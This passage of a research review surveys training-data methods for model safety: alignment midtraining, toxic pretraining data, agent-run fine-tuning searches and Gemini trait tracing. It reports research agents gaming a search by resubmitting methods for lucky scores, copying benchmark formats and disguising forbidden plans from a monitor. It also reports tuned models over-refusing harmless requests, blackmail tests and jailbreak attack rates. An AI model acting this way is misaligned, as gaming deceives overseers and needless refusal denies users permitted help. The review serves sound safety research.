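| Aligned documents added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and most of the benefit remained after post-training. The rate for the model trained with aligned documents was somewhat higher, at 13.2% on the covered questions, when the model was not instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

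The model trained on misaligned documents gave the most surprising result. It was the worst of the four before post-training but the second best afterwards, well ahead of the model trained on ordinary text. A developer who compared the models before post-training would have ranked them wrongly. But the timing of the documents seems to matter. When the team added misaligned documents only in midtraining or in a short extra stage after it, the finished models chose the misaligned action on about 42% of the covered questions, more often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation for the difference.

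Aligned documents also worked when added late in training. When they made up half of a final stage of 1 billion tokens, the finished model's rate was 9.4%, practically the same as when over ten times as many were spread through all of training. A developer could therefore try this on an existing model without repeating its pretraining.

Capability fell moderately. The average score over seven tests dropped from 49% to 45% when the aligned documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Scores on some individual tests fell further. Accuracy on easy science questions dropped from 85% to 74% when the documents were included throughout, but hardly changed when they were added late. With one run per dataset, the team can't tell how much of this is chance.

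It is less clear what the misalignment score measures. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format from texts on AI safety, so the questions without matching documents are still very similar to those with them. Stories about friendly AI characters in everyday plots improved the score much less than documents about the kind of dilemma used in the test. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may have worked mainly because they resemble the test. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size that was not trained on these documents, chose the misaligned action on only 7.7% of the questions with matching documents under the same prompt, so other training can produce an equally good score.

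The team also tested whether the aligned documents protect a model against emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning. They fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. Every model became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on aligned documents.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tested whether the effect extends to more realistic situations, using three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. After pretraining, one version trained on about 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues (about 340 million tokens), another trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third skipped this step. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning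 on mathematics, code and similar problems. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have masked the effect of the documents.

| Test | Aligned against misaligned documents | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | Aligned better | Aligned better, misaligned worse |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, one win each | Both the same or better |
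| Tasks for agents, on average | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The effect carried over on the original questions but was smaller than in the first study, and it was smaller still on the questions without matching documents. The kind of document made no consistent difference on the chat tests, which included deception in real ChatGPT conversations and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models. The model trained on aligned documents did better in a scenario that tempts it to blackmail someone, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. The agent tasks tested for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible coding problems, and which model did better varied by task.

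Both kinds of document improved some chat results compared with the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, whichever way the AI in the story behaves. This would fit the odd result in the first study, where early exposure to misaligned documents led to a better finished model, but it can't explain why late exposure led to a worse one.

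### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies don't really contradict each other, because they agree on the multiple-choice questions and Tice and colleagues ran no agent tasks. The effect on those questions survived OpenAI's reasoning training, so that training can't have erased everything the model learned from the documents. How closely the test resembles the documents seems to matter more. A question about what an AI would do in a described situation resembles them much more closely than a coding task with a broken test does.

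*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how a model can absorb a principle without acting on it. The team invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules pick the same crew. When the two rules later called for different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. In conversation, both versions still described and endorsed the charter about equally.

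Reinforcement training also weakened the effect. In a 26-billion-parameter model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement training without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew. The main experiments use one simple, invented task, but they make OpenAI's result less puzzling.

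Other kinds of document may work better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the rules and values the models were supposed to have, then fine-tuned them on examples of aligned behaviour. This substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agents. Baines and colleagues also cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), in which training on documents about a model's constitution improved results on unseen agent tests, and the gains could last through reinforcement training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, the documents shape what a model learns from later alignment training. The models in OpenAI's experiment had no later alignment training, so the experiment couldn't have shown this benefit. Repeating it with safety training after the documents would be the most useful next test.

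### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to reduce

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data, assuming that the model will then produce less of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that this can backfire once the model is trained further. A model trained on very little toxic text may represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so that suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. In their toy model, which had too few dimensions to keep all its patterns apart, adding examples of a rare pattern reduced its overlap with the others.

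They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ran from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, with two runs at each level. The table compares the 0% and 10% levels. An automatic rater scored toxicity from 0 to 100, where lower is better. Steering means shifting some of the model's internal activations away from toxicity while it generates text.

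| Later treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Polite instructions in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |

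The toxic data made the model worse without later treatment, but better on both tests with any of the four treatments. Under weak steering, it raised the loss on ordinary web text only slightly, from 2.63 to 2.65. Steering the clean model harder lowered its score on the second test to 20.41, close to the 20.09 of the model trained on toxic data, but raised its loss to 2.72. Strong steering increased loss more for the model trained on toxic data, to 3.23.

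Li and colleagues chose 10% because it gave the lowest toxicity on ToxiGen after steering, so the ToxiGen results probably overstate the benefit of steering slightly. The second test, which they didn't use to make that choice, gave mostly similar results. The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. Under strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful prompts with the clean model and 38.5% with the 10% model, a gap that chance could explain. The benefit also depends on steering, so anyone who runs an open copy of the 10% model without it gets a more toxic model than the clean one.

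These results look inconsistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where removing text clearly helped. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the effect depends on what the developer wants to remove. Facts about virology are precise and appear in few documents, so a model that never reads those documents can't easily work the facts out. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime needs no special knowledge, and a model can learn either from almost any text. It may also need some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it reliably. Their explanation fits the rest of the evidence fairly well, including the models that read early about misaligned AI and ended up better behaved.

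This makes it harder to choose a pretraining mixture with small trial runs. If developers scored the trial models straight after pretraining, the best mixture would contain no toxic text, just as the image generators in *No Safe Dose* did best with no unsafe images. If they scored the models after preference training, the best share would be about 10% to 15%. The best share is similar after supervised fine-tuning, but the gain over clean data is only about two points, which may not be worth the trouble. The trial runs would therefore need the same kind of post-training as the final model, and a developer who later changed that post-training would have to check the mixture again.

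## Automated searches scored on safety benchmarks and tested on unseen ones

In post-training, a trial run can use the actual model and take as little as half an hour, so a developer can try hundreds of datasets and training methods and run safety benchmarks on every resulting model. AI agents can also run this search themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten alignment failures to reduce, then tested the best methods on benchmarks and audits the agents had never seen.

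### How the agents searched

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of published methods. Each agent proposed a method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model. The agents shared a leaderboard and could build on each other's code.

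They could change both the training data and the training objective. They couldn't write the training answers themselves, copy answers from a larger model or use benchmark questions. Their instructions named the benchmarks that counted towards the score but didn't show any questions or identify the held-out benchmark.

The best method for deception, for example, trained the model, Gemma, to correct false statements in its prompts. Gemma can name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but may still go along with a document that says it is Sydney. The agent wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true or false. The target answers corrected the false statements and carried on from the true ones, so Gemma couldn't do well by contradicting everything. Gemma generated all of the answers except for short fixed phrases. The dataset had about 2,000 to 2,600 examples.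 Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, 94% used templates like these, 88% used public datasets and 74% used the model's own outputs.

### Headroom closed and the geometric mean

Each failure had three to five benchmarks that counted towards the score. For each benchmark, the team calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

headroom closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score).

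For example, the untrained model scored 0.577 on one hallucination benchmark. A trained model that scored 0.75 would close 0.173/0.423, or 41%, of the headroom. A model that scored lower than the untrained one would get a negative value.

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these values, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method doesn't improve the result on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero, however much it improves the others.

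This makes the score sensitive to noise when a method barely improves the result on one benchmark. Suppose three benchmarks have 200 questions each and an untrained model gets half of them right on each benchmark, so that each further right answer closes 1% of the headroom. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 1% scores 11.7%. One more right answer on the third benchmark raises this to 14.7%, and one fewer lowers it to zero.

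### What carried over to unseen tests

The table shows the score of the winning method for each failure.

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false when pressured | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
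| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the content | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
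| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

These scores are somewhat inflated, since each winner is the best of many noisy results. The held-out benchmarks are better evidence. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods did nothing, this would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

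Some held-out tests were closer than others to the tests used in the search. For prompt injection, the search used text-only benchmarks, while the held-out test used an agent with tools. The held-out tests for power seeking and privacy came from the same benchmarks as the search tests, but used new games for power seeking and a different regulation for privacy. The team also required each held-out test to involve the same mechanism as the other tests of that behaviour. The deception tests, for example, cover only lying under pressure, because a model that lies when told to may need a different fix.

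The final test was the Petri audit of the leading method with the best held-out score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 held conversations of one, three or five turns with the models and rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. The same methods also improved held-out benchmark and audit results for models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

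Each audit tested only for the failure the method was meant to reduce, so it would miss new problems elsewhere. The jailbreak audit used clearly harmful requests and gave its best rating to clear refusals, so it wouldn't reveal over-refusal.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. Starting the agents from a human idea made little difference to their results. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were very similar, since both trained the model to stand by its own honest answers.

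### Searching on one benchmark

To find out whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues ran one prompt-injection search with only the Open Prompt Injection benchmark and tested the winner on the others.

| Benchmark | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (used in the search) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent (the usual held-out test) | 69.4% |

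The first three are the benchmarks that the main search used. Their arithmetic mean is a moderate 20.3%, but nearly all of it comes from one test, and another got worse. The geometric score is zero, so an agent working with all three would have had to keep searching.

The method did as well on InjecAgent as on the benchmark it was optimised for. If the team had relied on its usual held-out test, it would have concluded that the method generalised. Chen and colleagues describe what the method learned as specific to the surface features of one benchmark, but this seems too strong given the InjecAgent result. More likely, the model learned to ignore commands buried in documents and tool outputs. Both benchmarks where it improved contain such commands, whereas Tensor Trust comes from an online game in which players attack a model directly. A single held-out benchmark can easily share whatever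 makes the original easy to improve on, so a developer needs several that differ from one another.

The team repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three separate groups of eight agents, each group optimising a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. When the team tested each group's winner on three other measures, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

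For each winner, one of the three measures rose and two fell. According to Chen and colleagues, one measure was the share of harmless prompts that the model answers, so at least one of the two that fell must have been a jailbreak benchmark. The improvement therefore didn't extend to jailbreaks in general. The average alone couldn't show this, because a model that resisted more jailbreaks but answered fewer harmless prompts could show no average change.

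These results fit the idea that a narrow target is easier to exploit, but they come from only two failures. The team also didn't vary the number of benchmarks gradually, so two well-chosen benchmarks might be nearly as good as five. A geometric mean also doesn't protect against a shortcut that works on every benchmark. For example, a model that refuses all requests would close nearly all the headroom on each of the three jailbreak benchmarks, so its geometric mean would be just as high as its arithmetic mean.

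### Gains from refusing more

The jailbreak searches used a separate check to reject any model that answered too few harmless prompts. On HarmBench, the methods that failed this check closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One model answered only 6% of the harmless prompts, when the minimum was 58%. Without the check, the search would probably have picked a model that answered too few harmless prompts to be useful.

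The same thing happened on larger models. Twelve agents spent a week fine-tuning GLM-4-32B, and another twelve worked on Qwen2.5-72B. They tried to improve ten Petri audit safety ratings at once. A geometric mean across all ten would too often be zero, so the team took the geometric mean of the improvements, counting only the ratings that improved, and multiplied it by the share of ratings that improved. Improving five of the ten by 40% each scores 20%, the same as improving all ten by 20%. By this formula, the single-benchmark prompt-injection method would have scored 7.9% on its three benchmarks.

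Among acceptable models, the best GLM scored 21.6% and the best Qwen scored 38.7%. The agents found higher-scoring models, but these refused too much. The table compares two versions of GLM on some of the ten ratings. The last row gives a separate over-refusal rating from 1 to 10, on which the untrained model scored 1.011.

| Rating | Best accepted model | Highest-scoring rejected model |
|---|---|---|
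| Overall score | 21.6% | 48.0% |
| Help with harmful acts | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 42.5% | 73.7% |
| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Over-refusal | 1.047 | 1.871 |

If every case of over-refusal were a flat refusal rated 10, the rejected model would refuse a harmless request in about one in ten conversations, and the accepted model in about one in 200. Refusing more improved even the rating for concealed uncertainty, probably because a model that declines to answer can't be overconfident.

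Of the 73 rejected GLM models, 69 failed the over-refusal check. The ten safety goals conflicted much less with one another than with helpfulness. About a third of the GLM models and more than half of the Qwen models improved all ten ratings. The main drawback of increasing safety was therefore reduced helpfulness, as in many of the fine-tuning experiments that varied the share of safety data.

The over-refusal check was also weaker than it looks. The team rated over-refusal on the same adversarial conversations as safety, where harmless requests are probably less common than in ordinary use. Both winners only just passed. Picking the highest score among models that pass a noisy check can favour models that pass by mistake, as with the safety filters that Wachi and colleagues studied.

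### A capability check that missed moderate losses

The capability check in the ten main searches used MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions). The team rejected a model if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model.

The appendix to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) shows that IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, although the paper says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The drop was 9.5 to 12.0 points for the methods targeting prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points for reward hacking and 5 for social bias. General knowledge scores did not fall for eight of the ten methods.

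The check missed these losses because IFEval and GSM8K had only 200 questions each, and a score had to fall by about 11 to 13 points before the two intervals separated. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. In a later version of the paper, they changed "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" it.

It would have been better to test whether the difference between the scores was significant, using the same data, because requiring two confidence intervals not to overlap is much stricter. At the 5% level, this test would detect a fall of about 8 to 9 points, and would probably have rejected the five methods with the largest IFEval losses. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would usually detect even smaller losses.

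The IFEval score fell in all ten searches. The searches used only five different untrained models, so some of them share a starting score. Even allowing for this, noise alone would lower all ten scores only about once in 200 times.

The safety training may directly cause the loss. A model that learns to ignore commands in a document, or to stand firm under pressure, may also learn to ignore legitimate instructions. The agent that wrote the winning deception method expected this problem and included examples of following harmless formatting instructions, but the model's IFEval score still fell by about 10 points. A developer choosing a data mixture should test the abilities most similar to the behaviour being trained away, with enough questions to detect a loss that users would notice.

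### Audit scores near the top of the leaderboard

Methods with higher benchmark scores should also get better audit results, and up to a point they did. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 conversations each. A lower audit rating means safer behaviour.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
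| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. For prompt injection, the middle method achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points. For deception, the winner did slightly worse than the middle method, and the lowest-ranked method did worse than no training, although its benchmark score was positive.

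With only four methods for each of two failures, Chen and colleagues can't say whether the gains stop. Each deception rating is uncertain by about 0.6 points, so the winner could be up to 0.65 points safer than the middle method or 1.1 points less safe. The team suggests that the benchmarks may provide no more useful information, the small models may already be as safe as half an hour of training can make them, or the gains may continue more slowly. Flattening alone isn't a sign of harm, as in the earlier selection example with normal errors.

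Another experiment gives a stronger reason for caution. The team repeated the sycophancy and power-seeking searches but allowed only methods that a judge model considered surprising. For sycophancy, this raised the best benchmark score from 23% to 34%, but the audit result got worse and was barely better than the untrained model's. For power seeking, the score stayed at 41% while the audit result improved greatly. Each comparison involves only one pair of searches, so the differences may be due to luck. Still, if two methods with the same score can differ this much in an audit, small differences in score are a poor basis for choosing between the leading methods. A developer would do better to take several methods from the upper half of the leaderboard and choose among them using audits, over-refusal and capability, with a fresh test at the end.

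### How much the data contributed

The agents could change both the data and the training objective, so the main results don't show which mattered more. For sycophancy, the team ran three more searches with restrictions. The first allowed only supervised fine-tuning on public datasets, used word for word. The second allowed supervised fine-tuning on any data the agents could construct. The third also allowed a KL term, like the penalty in Azarbal and colleagues' experiments, with a frozen copy of the model as the reference. For example, the frozen copy might be given a question without the user's opinion, while the model being trained is given the same question with the opinion and learns to answer as the copy does.

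The table shows how much headroom each search's best method closed overall and on two of the three benchmarks. The feedback benchmark tests whether a model's comments on a text depend on what the user thinks of the text. The other benchmark uses people's accounts of personal conflicts.

| What the agents could use | Overall | Feedback | Personal conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
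| Supervised fine-tuning, any data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with a KL term, any data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| No restriction | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the data. They are probably right in this case, but part of the gap comes from using the geometric mean. The overall scores imply that the score on the third benchmark was about 2% when the search could choose any data but had to use supervised fine-tuning, and 8% when it was unrestricted. The arithmetic means are then about 13% and 36%. By that measure, changing only the data achieved more than a third of the unrestricted improvement, compared with a sixth by the geometric mean. Changing only the data worked fairly well on feedback but hardly at all on personal conflicts.

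The search with any data also did worse than the one with public data only. The first search should have been able to use everything the second did, so 4.5% is only the best the agents found, not the most that a free choice of data could achieve. Each search ran only once, and chance can make a large difference. In other sycophancy searches, the team removed the leaderboard, the literature survey or internet access, and the best scores ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%. Repeating the same search changed the result by more than the gaps between these conditions. The difference between 18.7% and 26.4% could therefore easily be chance, but the difference between 4.5% and 26.4% is probably real.

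Data and objective are also less distinct than they appear in the table. One common form of KL term has the same average effect as supervised fine-tuning on random samples of the frozen model's answers. The KL term uses the full set of word probabilities, and that extra information could matter a lot when training lasts only half an hour. The right data might recover much of the gain with more samples and more time.

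Using more data didn't seem to help. In seven of the ten main searches, a method's score had almost no correlation with the size of its training set. The typical size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. The agents didn't vary the amount of data while keeping everything else the same, so a given method might still improve with more examples.

A search that changed only the data did much better on a far more capable model. The team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than Sonnet. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best contained about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, and training on it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8,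 after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

Several differences could explain why data alone did so much better here:

- The early Opus had already gone through supervised training that included alignment data, so a few examples may have been enough to bring out behaviour it had already learned. The sycophancy searches used a model with 2 billion parameters.
- Opus had a different test. Its score came from audits covering ten failures, so it isn't on the same scale as a geometric mean of three sycophancy benchmarks.
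- Sonnet used the audit to choose the best dataset, so the audit was no longer an independent test. In the main searches, the team had kept it for the end.

The last difference also affects the comparison with the released model, because the 65% is the best of more than 50 results on the audit that guided the search, while the 72% is a single model's result. The real gap may therefore be wider than seven points. The team would need to run a different audit on both models to find out.

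The paper also compares the 2,400 examples with the 300,000 preference pairs used for Tülu 3, an open model. The two aren't directly comparable, because the early Opus already had some alignment training and the search covered only ten failures. The result still suggests that a small, well-chosen dataset can make a large difference late in training, as the aligned documents did in Tice and colleagues' experiments.

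### Cheating and failures without a benchmark

Agents that search for a high score may also break the rules to get one. A monitoring system checked the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. One resubmitted method reached the top three of a leaderboard, but none of the reported winners came from cheating.

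The true number could be higher, since the monitor could catch only what appeared in the records. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent could do more damage. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argue that optimisation concentrates agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. The blog post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports similar problems in three case studies at Arcadia Impact, where some agents cheated openly when told to raise a score. It also found that the scores often failed to measure what the task was meant to achieve, even when agents followed the rules.

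Resubmitting a method is the most relevant kind of cheating for data mixtures, because a developer can do much the same thing by accident. A developer who tests 20 nearly identical mixtures and keeps the best is also selecting mostly for luck. Retraining the top few with new random seeds and scoring them on new questions would remove much of the advantage that comes from luck.

Even a well-run search can only reduce failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark, and that some may appear only when an agent works for days, so each trial would take far longer than half an hour. They also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement training on other tasks. Such training greatly weakened the effect of the charter documents in Baines and colleagues' experiments, so a developer who plans to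 do more of it should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

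## Tracing unwanted behaviour back to post-training data

A developer who finds an unwanted trait in a finished model can look for the training examples that caused it and remove them. Learned selectors such as SEAL and S-BDS similarly assume that dropping examples that score badly makes the trained model safer. In June 2026, two teams tested this idea on data used to train real chat models. Google DeepMind found that filtering left two of Gemini's traits almost unchanged. The company Goodfire largely repaired weakened refusals in four models by removing 5% of their preference data.

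### The stage at which Gemini acquires its traits

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only Gemini's supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The released models had also gone through later stages, such as reinforcement learning. The tests included single-prompt dilemmas adapted from Petri, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, a programming task on which the model could cheat, and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly across the tests.

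The later stages therefore seem to have changed these traits very little. One commenter on the post noted that the comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and pretraining. Another suggested that Gemini's reinforcement training may be bad at improving safety, in which case other companies' models could give a different result. Google DeepMind doesn't extend its finding to other model families. Reinforcement training could also be the original source of a trait, because a model trained that way may write the responses used to fine-tune the next model.

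### Dropping responses and replacing them

Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* looks for the source of three traits. The first is date confusion, which means doubting that the year is 2026. The team measured it with 800 requests to summarise documents from that year. The second is negative emotion, the distress Gemini expresses when a user keeps telling it it's wrong. The third is blackmail, in a test the team calls highly contrived.

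The team took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model without these traits, and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them in several runs that differed only in the responses. One set of responses came with the Olmo data, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's responses but not with those from the Olmo data. Negative emotion fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and it made little difference which model wrote the responses.

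Next, the team picked out the 734 prompts where either Gemini's response or the Olmo response mentions a date. It replaced or dropped the responses to these prompts and left the rest alone.

| Responses to the date prompts (7%) | Responses to the other prompts (93%) | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Dropped | Olmo | No |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Dropped | Gemini | Yes |

Replacing Gemini's date responses removed the trait, but dropping those prompts had almost no effect. The same pattern held for blackmail, with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

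Google DeepMind describes these prompt sets as sufficient and necessary for the traits. "Necessary" seems wrong, since date confusion persists without any of Gemini's responses to the date prompts. Replacing those responses probably works because it adds several hundred examples of a model treating dates normally.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose date confusion appears whenever the contributions of all the training responses add up to a positive total. Each Gemini response contributes +1 on a date prompt and +0.05 on any other, and each Olmo response contributes the same amount with the opposite sign. With Gemini's responses throughout, the total is 734 + 463 = 1,197. Dropping the date prompts leaves 463, which is still positive, while replacing their responses with Olmo's gives 463 − 734 = −271. The calculation also reproduces the first two rows of the table. The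 sharp threshold is a simplification, because date confusion rose smoothly when the team mixed in Gemini responses at random.

Blackmail was easier to induce. Nearly every subset the team tried affected it, including Gemini's responses to just 89 safety-dataset prompts that at least one of the models had refused. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to role-play. If so, the test partly measures willingness to go along with a story, and a developer who lowered the score by changing the role-play responses might not make the model safer in real work.

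### Seven possible explanations

The team considered seven reasons why filtering might fail. The table sets out how each one fares for date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples of the trait, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| The model infers a general character from the responses, and the trait fits that character | Still possible |
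| The model recognises itself as the Gemini it read about in pretraining | Simple versions are unlikely, because the three traits behave differently |
| Subliminal learning passes on the trait through unrelated data | Some evidence against |
| The prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely, because changing only the responses changes the trait |
| Unusual prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Unlikely, for the same reason |
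| Pretraining fixes the trait permanently | Unlikely, because the Olmo responses remove it |

The evidence therefore favours the first two explanations but doesn't distinguish between them. Google DeepMind counts the smooth rise in date confusion as mild evidence that the model infers a character. But undetected mild examples would produce the same rise, because each extra batch of Gemini responses would add more of them.

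Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated subliminal learning in 2025. In the standard experiment, which *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove any visible reference to cats and fine-tune a copy of the original model on 10,000 sequences. This "student" never sees the instruction, yet it becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Filtering the training data for signs of the trait could not prevent this.

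Google DeepMind argues that subliminal learning is an unlikely cause because the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the student, Gemini 3 Flash, started training from different initial parameters. Subliminal learning is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same model. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as random fine-tuning prompts probably do. A better reason to doubt subliminal learning is that Gemini's responses to the date prompts were enough on their own to produce date confusion, which suggests ordinary imitation. Subliminal learning could still contribute to the date confusion that remains after filtering.

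The effect also varies a lot between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a much larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma, and essentially none in Ministral. Its cause is unsettled. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) lists several proposals, including links between particular tokens, as well as a shift in internal activations that the student copies from the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning.

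### Predicting what preference data will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for problems before training starts. They work with Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Their main dataset is Dolci, about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 released with its Olmo 3 models.

The researchers first run both responses in each pair through the model from before preference training. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activations into many features, records which features each response activates. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as refusing or citing scripture. The researchers group features that tend to occur together.

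The team then sorts the pairs into 512 topics without looking at which response is preferred. For each pair, a feature scores +1 if only the preferred response activates it enough to count, −1 if only the rejected response does, and 0 otherwise. The prediction for a group of features on a topic is

average score on that topic − average score on all other topics.

Suppose the refusal features average −0.30 on pairs about illegal activity and −0.05 elsewhere. The difference of −0.25 predicts that training will make refusals less common on that topic. The team ranks only differences with the same sign in both halves of the data.

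Bhalla and colleagues trained a Llama model on Dolci and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. The predictions explained 90% of the variation (R² = 0.9). A second analysis, which starts from narrow types of prompt, explained 58%. Many of those types make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to have a noticeable effect.

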